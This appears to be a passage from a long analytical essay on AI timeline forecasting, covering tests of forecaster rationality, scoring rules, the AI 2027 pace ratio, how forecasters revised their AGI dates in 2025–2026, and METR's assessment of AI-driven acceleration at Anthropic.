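The equality holds only on average, so this does not by itself show that she is irrational. Another rational forecaster might drop from 20% to almost zero on the first piece of news, which would give a movement of 0.04 and a fall in uncertainty of nearly 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin's limits for a single forecast permit a lot of movement because they have to allow for every possible kind of news. For a forecast that starts at 20%, their formula allows a movement of about 2.2 before one can reject rationality with 95% confidence, and she would need 109 round trips to reach that.

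The earlier limit of 0.5% on the chance of ten such round trips is much stricter because it concerns one particular pattern. That limit is a fair test if someone chose the two levels in advance, but less so if a critic picked them after looking at her record.

The test works better on many forecasts at once. A researcher averages the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty, then checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take 15 questions with ten of these round trips on each.

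They applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. In a large betting market on sports, the excess was under 5%.

A forecaster with poor habits can still pass the test. Someone who has said 5% since 2020 and ignored all news since then passes, because her forecast hasn't moved and her uncertainty hasn't fallen. The test is also weak at detecting a bad starting estimate, and it cannot detect any error in a revision that starts from exactly 50%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong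 evidence. Overreaction produces too much movement and underreaction too little, so a forecaster who overreacts to every product launch but underreacts to a real breakthrough might pass overall.

Most published AI timelines cannot be tested this way, because they give dates rather than probabilities. Probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far they can reasonably move. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected dates, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if the possible dates are spread widely enough. Median dates can also move a lot in response to little evidence. If a forecaster thinks AGI will come either around 2030 or around 2060, with nearly equal probability, a small piece of news can move her median by decades. To make her revisions testable, she would have to give her probability for the same year each time, or say how spread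 out her distribution of dates is.

### Scoring the questions that have resolved

Once the answer to a question is known, one can score the forecast against it. The two most common scores are:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

log score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. Someone who said 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the event happens, and 0.64 and 1.61 if it does not. Someone who said 99% and was wrong gets 0.98 and 4.61, so the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Augenblick and Rabin's uncertainty, p(1 − p), is the Brier score a forecaster expects from her own forecast.

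Forecasters increasingly register predictions about AI that resolve within a year or so. On Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster reviewed her December 2024 answers to 11 questions about the end of 2025. Five were about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one about revenue and one about public interest in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people about the same year. Half of them expected that by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

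It is tempting to trust the 2030 forecasts of whoever did best on 2025. That makes sense only if people with different long-term views also gave different answers about 2025, and often they don't. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But their median dates for an eight-hour horizon were as much as nine years apart. Any result for the end of 2026 will give all three groups similar scores, so it will say very little about which of those dates is best. (Before the survey had even closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.)

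Eleven questions about the same year also provide less evidence than 11 independent tests would, because one unexpectedly good model can settle several of them. Even accurate benchmark predictions don't show how high the scores must be for AC.

A good short-term record still suggests that the forecaster knows what current models can do and doesn't exaggerate. A bad record can be more informative, particularly if her argument for AGI by 2028 depended on the predictions she got wrong.

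### The pace ratio

A detailed scenario can be checked long before its final date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted figures for revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and more on specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared these with what had happened by the end of 2025 and expressed the result as a ratio of actual to predicted progress. A ratio of 1 means AI is progressing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

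The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much by October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

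Combining the predictions requires deciding how much each should count. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so if every prediction counts equally, computing power makes up almost half of the result. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first, because most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable a model will be with a given amount of computing power. This is reasonable, but it lowers the ratio considerably.

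The result for a single metric can also depend on which trajectory is taken as the scenario's prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by the ratio gives a new date. *AI 2027* puts the full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. The table shows the same calculation for the other ratios.

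| What counts | Pace ratio | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| Average of categories, lowest version | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| Average of categories, highest version | 0.66 | December 2027 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |
| Time horizon only, central trajectory | 1.04 | December 2026 |

These dates assume that the pace stays constant. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved its estimate from late 2027 to mid-2028.

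In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and got a ratio of 0.7 to 0.9. AI progress may well have sped up, but the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest, and the late-2025 figures for computing power. The two ratios therefore cover different sets of predictions, and the difference between them doesn't reflect only a change in the pace of progress. Comparing only the predictions graded both times would have been more informative.

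Progress on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, is hard to grade for a different reason. The group now thinks uplift in early 2025 was lower than it believed when it wrote the scenario. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year, so uplift looks far behind schedule even though it grew a lot during 2025. An author at the AI Futures Project said in a reply to a reader that this arguably grades the scenario too harshly.

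The ratio also assumes that events follow the scenario's path, only at a different speed, so it cannot represent a predicted event that never happens. In *AI 2027*, for example, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario should perhaps have included more surprising events, though any particular one would probably not have occurred.

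Progress can be slower than a scenario but still faster than its writers expected. The scenario's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond AC, was March 2027, but Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, which implied a pace of about 0.4 or less. The measured pace of 0.65 was slower than the scenario but, taken alone, gave him a reason to expect the milestone sooner.

### Forecasts collected before the evidence

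With all of these methods, it is hard to tell afterwards how much a particular piece of news should have changed the forecast. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster states this in advance by giving both her current probability and the probability she would give if a specified event occurred. Converting both to odds and dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio she attaches to the event.

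In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. For the main question, participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier rate of progress. They then answered again, assuming AI had reached various levels of skill at AI research.

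The median expert gave the speed-up a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. On the assumption that AI turned out to be better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. The likelihood ratio was about 2.5 for the superforecasters and 1.03 for the experts.

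By the averaging rule, the superforecasters can have given this result at most a 44% chance, because they are at 8% today and say it would take them to 18%. The experts' answers imply no useful limit. The experts may have largely expected the result already, or thought it would add little. Since their medians come from eight people, the lack of a useful limit may also be an accident of who was in the middle.

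Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of their members already expected that to happen by 2027.

The survey also covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. Superforecasters gave each event a median probability below 0.5%, while experts gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their estimates substantially, and by similar proportions, when they assumed that progress had tripled or even grown tenfold. But the gap remained because the superforecasters had started so low. Evidence that largely settled the disagreement about speed would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement about harm.

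METR describes the results as only suggestive. Participants' answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, which makes the medians fragile, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. The forecasts were also conditional on test results, though the same method would work for deployment experience, such as a year of unsupervised use inside an AI company or a serious accident.

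A conditional forecast made in advance gives us something to compare the later forecast with, although people may not do what they said they would and real events rarely match a condition exactly. If a superforecaster said she would forecast 18% if the month-long projects succeeded, but goes to 50% when they do, either she learned something that the condition left out or she reacted more strongly than she had thought she should.

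## Have forecasters moved their dates earlier or later?

Most forecasters who publish dates for powerful AI moved them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The largest changes came from a small group of people who already expected it soon. Broader groups, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, changed their views much less.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed series of dates. Even when *AI 2027* came out, the team mostly expected events to happen later than in the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single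 year and that their medians were somewhat later.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | AC |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | AC |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | SAR |

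Between April 2025 and January 2026, both men moved their dates later by one to two years. Kokotajlo did so because of better forecasting models and "slightly slower than expected progress in general", according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the original timeline forecast. Experience of real use seems to have mattered to other people. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many had moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. According to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, he added that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, and that people were starting to notice the real world's inertia.

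Both men then reversed direction and moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in a single update. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland estimated 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. The group pointed to commercial use too, noting that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

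In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians had each moved about half a year earlier, returning roughly to their April 2025 dates. But sixteen months had passed since then, so the milestone was now much closer. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

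The forecasts differ much more in their late dates than in their medians. Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. All three gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027. Their disagreement therefore matters much more for planning a career than for planning the next year.

The November revision was the largest. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put his 50% point for SAR just before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Because AC comes before SAR, Lifland's median for AC must also have moved earlier by at least two years. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

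### Other people with published dates

An April 2026 chart of changing AGI timelines covers forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts using similar definitions of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, dates usually moved later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, whose median was about 2033 in early 2026. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

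The chart is a rough guide. Its creator grouped the forecasts into four dates, estimated some of the uncertainty ranges, and accepted definitions of AGI that were only loosely similar. People are also more likely to publish a new forecast when they have changed their minds, so the chart may omit people who looked at the same evidence and didn't change their forecasts.

FutureSearch had been the most conservative of the groups that worked on the *AI 2027* timelines, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. During 2025 the others moved their dates later, towards FutureSearch's. Nikola Jurkovic, for example, went from expecting AGI in about three years to about four, and by January 2026 his median was the end of 2029. In April 2026 FutureSearch moved its forecast one year earlier, to 2031.

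The FutureSearch review says its author found the scenario far-fetched at first, but that many of the scenario's details now seem uncomfortably close to reality. His examples include Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and a dispute in which the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The first example bears on when a superhuman coder will arrive, because a model that is good at finding flaws is probably also a better programmer, but it is harder to see how the second does. He admits he cannot measure a story's overall accuracy, and a one-year revision seems a reasonable response to this kind of evidence.

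Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also moved his forecasts in both directions. He had thought it quite plausible that AI would progress unusually fast in 2025. It didn't, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he lowered his chance of full automation of AI research before 2028. He saw a reasonable case for raising his chance of full automation by 2033, since the time-horizon trend had held up, but he did not think it outweighed the disappointments. In 2026 he came to expect faster progress, after finding that he had underestimated how well agents do on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected 50% time horizons on those tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. Redwood Research now estimates that they are around 20 times as long.

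By November 2026, alarm about the next year or two had spread through much of the AI safety community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that fears of rogue superintelligence used to focus on perhaps a decade ahead and now focus on the next few years. A few formerly sceptical observers have also partly changed their minds. But according to the article, the consensus even within this community is that the most extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

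The forecasters who changed their dates in November provide few independent judgments, because they were mostly reacting to the same report and read each other's drafts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. She also works at METR, though she took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. She extrapolates the measured speed-up to superintelligence within a year, but she calls this "naive", so it shouldn't count as another forecaster's median.

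### Panels and surveys

The best evidence about a broader group comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose matched panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved their gap with the experts. The general public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25.

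The change looks smaller in the averages than in panelists' most likely outcomes. The share of experts whose most likely level was 8, the "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7, the "technology of the decade", to level 8 by spring. Both comparisons are fair. If a panelist moves from 45% on level 7 and 40% on level 8 to 40% and 45%, her most likely level changes, but her expected level rises by only 0.05.

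This panel's results fit the general shift in 2026 towards forecasts of faster AI progress, but they can't confirm the reversal. The panel was surveyed only twice, so a panelist who lowered her forecast in autumn 2025 and raised it again in the spring would appear not to have changed it. The second survey closed on 11 May, almost six months before METR's report, so it doesn't show whether the experts shared the alarm in November.

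Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts have only moved earlier. The median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the next, in December 2024. The samples are not matched, and the latest survey predates the wide use of coding agents, so it can't show how researchers reacted to them.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

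Forecasters may have moved their dates because they kept getting things wrong and corrected themselves. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
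|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

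The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. They were furthest off on Cybench, where some had assumed companies would be reluctant to publish a high score on a hacking test. They were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because they expected developers to train hard for it.

Revenue was almost double the forecast. The survey's organisers gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, which explains a little of the gap. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

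The survey also had four yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, which left three questions to score. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the weapons forecast was clearly too low because many respondents doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

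An older set of forecasts did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute convened 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risk. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and the institute published its first accuracy results that September.

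### Benchmarks, revenue and mathematics in 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception, since what they expected within 6 months generally took 6 to 18 months.

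Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before then. The Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

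Forecasters could have foreseen the progress on FrontierMath. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the typical respondent correctly predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. The typical panelist answered later but still expected a lower score for the end of 2026.

Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the size of benchmark gains. When a score grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

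Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario most people considered extreme, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

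The largest errors were in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet fully validated the result, which could take years, but by October OpenAI had also claimed solutions to hundreds of other long-standing problems. In November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict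 the breakthroughs. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's review is limited because he took part in the contest he is grading and chose which forecasts to discuss. Many of the misses also share a cause, since anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have guessed too low on several benchmarks at once. The misses are therefore better evidence that forecasters misjudged that trend than that they have poor judgment in general, as a simple count might suggest.

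### What forecasters overestimated, or rightly expected to be slow

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". He also expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high.

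Public concern grew more slowly than forecasters expected. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis overestimated it about threefold, and some predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to attract attention. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls public salience the project's biggest predictive error, although the project suspects that the survey question it chose was a poor measure of salience.

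The same group also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2025. A writer at Second Thoughts points out that, by the group's own estimate, the speedup had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted, though part of that gap comes from the group lowering its starting estimate.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that recent forecasts still make this kind of error. He uses internal OpenAI data on real research tasks. The length of task that agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, forecasters can underestimate AI's benchmark results and overestimate its usefulness in the same year.

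### Did the misses cause the revisions?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project largely moved their dates with the pace of progress, later when progress in 2025 was slower than they had expected and earlier when progress in 2026 was faster. But progress in 2025 was close to what Epoch AI's respondents predicted on most benchmarks, and much faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. The same results could therefore move Kokotajlo's date later while giving a typical superforecaster good reason to expect more from AI.

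The size of a group's errors does not reliably predict how much it will revise its forecasts. Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public together as the people who underestimated AI the most. On the matched question, superforecasters then revised more than any other group, while the public hardly changed its forecast, possibly because superforecasters keep track of their mistakes and most members of the public probably never learned how their predictions turned out. The two groups may also differ in how much they think a benchmark score matters for 2040.

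Forecasters also disagree about what benchmarks mean, which weakens the link between errors in their benchmark predictions and changes in their timelines. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI also contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. It says a crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards AGI. A surprisingly high score might move Lifland's date a long way but barely change Erdil's.

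Cotra sharply raised one of her forecasts for 2026 but left a more important number unchanged. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March she had abandoned that forecast, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not take the exact figure seriously. But Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time, and ten months remained in the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

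She put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10% in January and again in March. In between, other forecasters had told her that seemed too high, but the new evidence made her comfortable with it again. She thought full automation would also require better research judgment and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than people. A longer time horizon on software tasks is only weak evidence about those abilities.

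The November 2026 revision is the clearest case of a surprise moving a forecast date. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as showing that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

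thezvi himself made only minor changes after the report, because he had already moved his dates earlier. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people are now treating superintelligence that year as the default outcome. He also thinks that many of those who revised sharply in November should have done so months before, when OpenAI and Anthropic described how fast they were progressing internally. If he is right, some of the November revision was a late response to older evidence, and its size overstates how much the METR report added.

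## How does evidence from use become a date?

To get a date out of experience with AI, a forecaster needs a quantity that grows as AI improves, an estimate of how fast it grows, and a guess at how large it will be when the milestone arrives. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the rest is arithmetic:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(value at the milestone ÷ value today)

If either value is off by a factor of two, her date is off by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes the estimated wait by the same proportion.

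The AI Futures Project used to make this calculation for AC with time horizons, which come from tests. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two quantities that come mainly from use: the uplift AI gives software engineers at AI companies, and the leading AI company's revenue.

### Time horizon

In spring, Kokotajlo estimated that an AC would need a one-year horizon at 80% success and that horizons would double every four months. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is about 9.3 doublings from METR's longest measured horizon of about 3 hours, which would take 37 months. His earlier guess of a three-year horizon would add six months.

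The wait depends more on whether the doublings speed up. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait falls from 37 months to 25. Lifland and colleagues note that people disagree strongly about how much speedup to expect, and that their forecasts differ enormously as a result.

The group also doubts that anyone knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. A company might still need engineers to notice that it is building the wrong thing, no matter how long the tasks its agents can finish.

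### Uplift

The group's simple uplift model assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that coding uplift was 2x, that (uplift − 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that a company would reach AC at 20x.

The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. The date changes a lot with the starting value:

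| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to 20x | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The other two starting values come from real evidence. METR's trial of working developers found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and coding uplift is presumably higher. His 2x is a judgment about how much to trust each source, and using the survey instead of the trial would move the date by more than a year and a half.

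The growth rate depends even more on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. In surveys, their reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. But the model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out when the trend would have reached its level, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have made his wait 15 months instead of 21.

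Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but the estimated growth rate may still be right. If they always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is correct but the starting value is one doubling too high, so the forecast date is five months too early. It would be worse if their exaggeration grew over time, perhaps with enthusiasm inside the company, because the surveys would then show growth that wasn't happening.

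The guess about uplift at AC matters less. In the group's full model, uplift at AC is 32x in the median case, and using that instead of 20x adds less than four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity is the main reason the group prefers uplift to time horizons.

The full model also lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more coding tasks, and includes changes in computing power and research staff. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for AC was November 2027, half a year earlier than the date from his simple calculation.

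### Revenue

For the revenue route, the group relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the ECI. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it reached AC, then works out when the index will be high enough to correspond to that revenue.

Suppose she guesses $1 trillion a year and the leading company now earns $65 billion, so revenue has to grow about 15-fold. At tenfold growth a year, that takes 14 months. The group expects growth to slow, and uses a median rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, it takes 18 months. A guess of $3 trillion would add another seven months.

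Revenue has one clear advantage over a benchmark because customers pay for help with their own messy work. But nobody has a good way to choose the trillion-dollar figure. A company close to AC might earn much less than expected because it keeps its best models for its own research, or much more because it raises its prices. The relation between revenue and capability may also stop being exponential, even if profit margins and the computing power set aside for customers don't change.

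Total revenue growth can also speed up without any company growing faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Over that period OpenAI grew 3- or 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total rose.

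If one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $10 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate changes. A forecaster who follows whichever company is larger has a similar problem, because the growth rate she measures jumps when one company overtakes the other.

### Three routes, one set of guesses

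The three routes gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. This is reasonable, but the routes are less independent than they look. One person chose all the inputs, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own inputs for it.

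The three routes also rely on the same model of AI progress. The group uses each route to estimate how capable an AI has to be to count as an AC, then uses the model to estimate when a company will reach that level. If progress sped up, all three dates would be too late. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the group reason to think progress had sped up.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

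METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and records of what the company spent running AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

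METR first asked whether progress had sped up. The AECI result of 1.9 times the old rate depends a lot on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times without them, in the system card (the technical document published with a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

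METR then asked how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It is confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up, in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), Rodriguez says the timing is consistent with AI being a cause, because progress sped up around the time that Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

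Finally, METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within a year, such as a shortage of data, of computing power for experiments, or of new algorithmic ideas. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but it isn't confident about this because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

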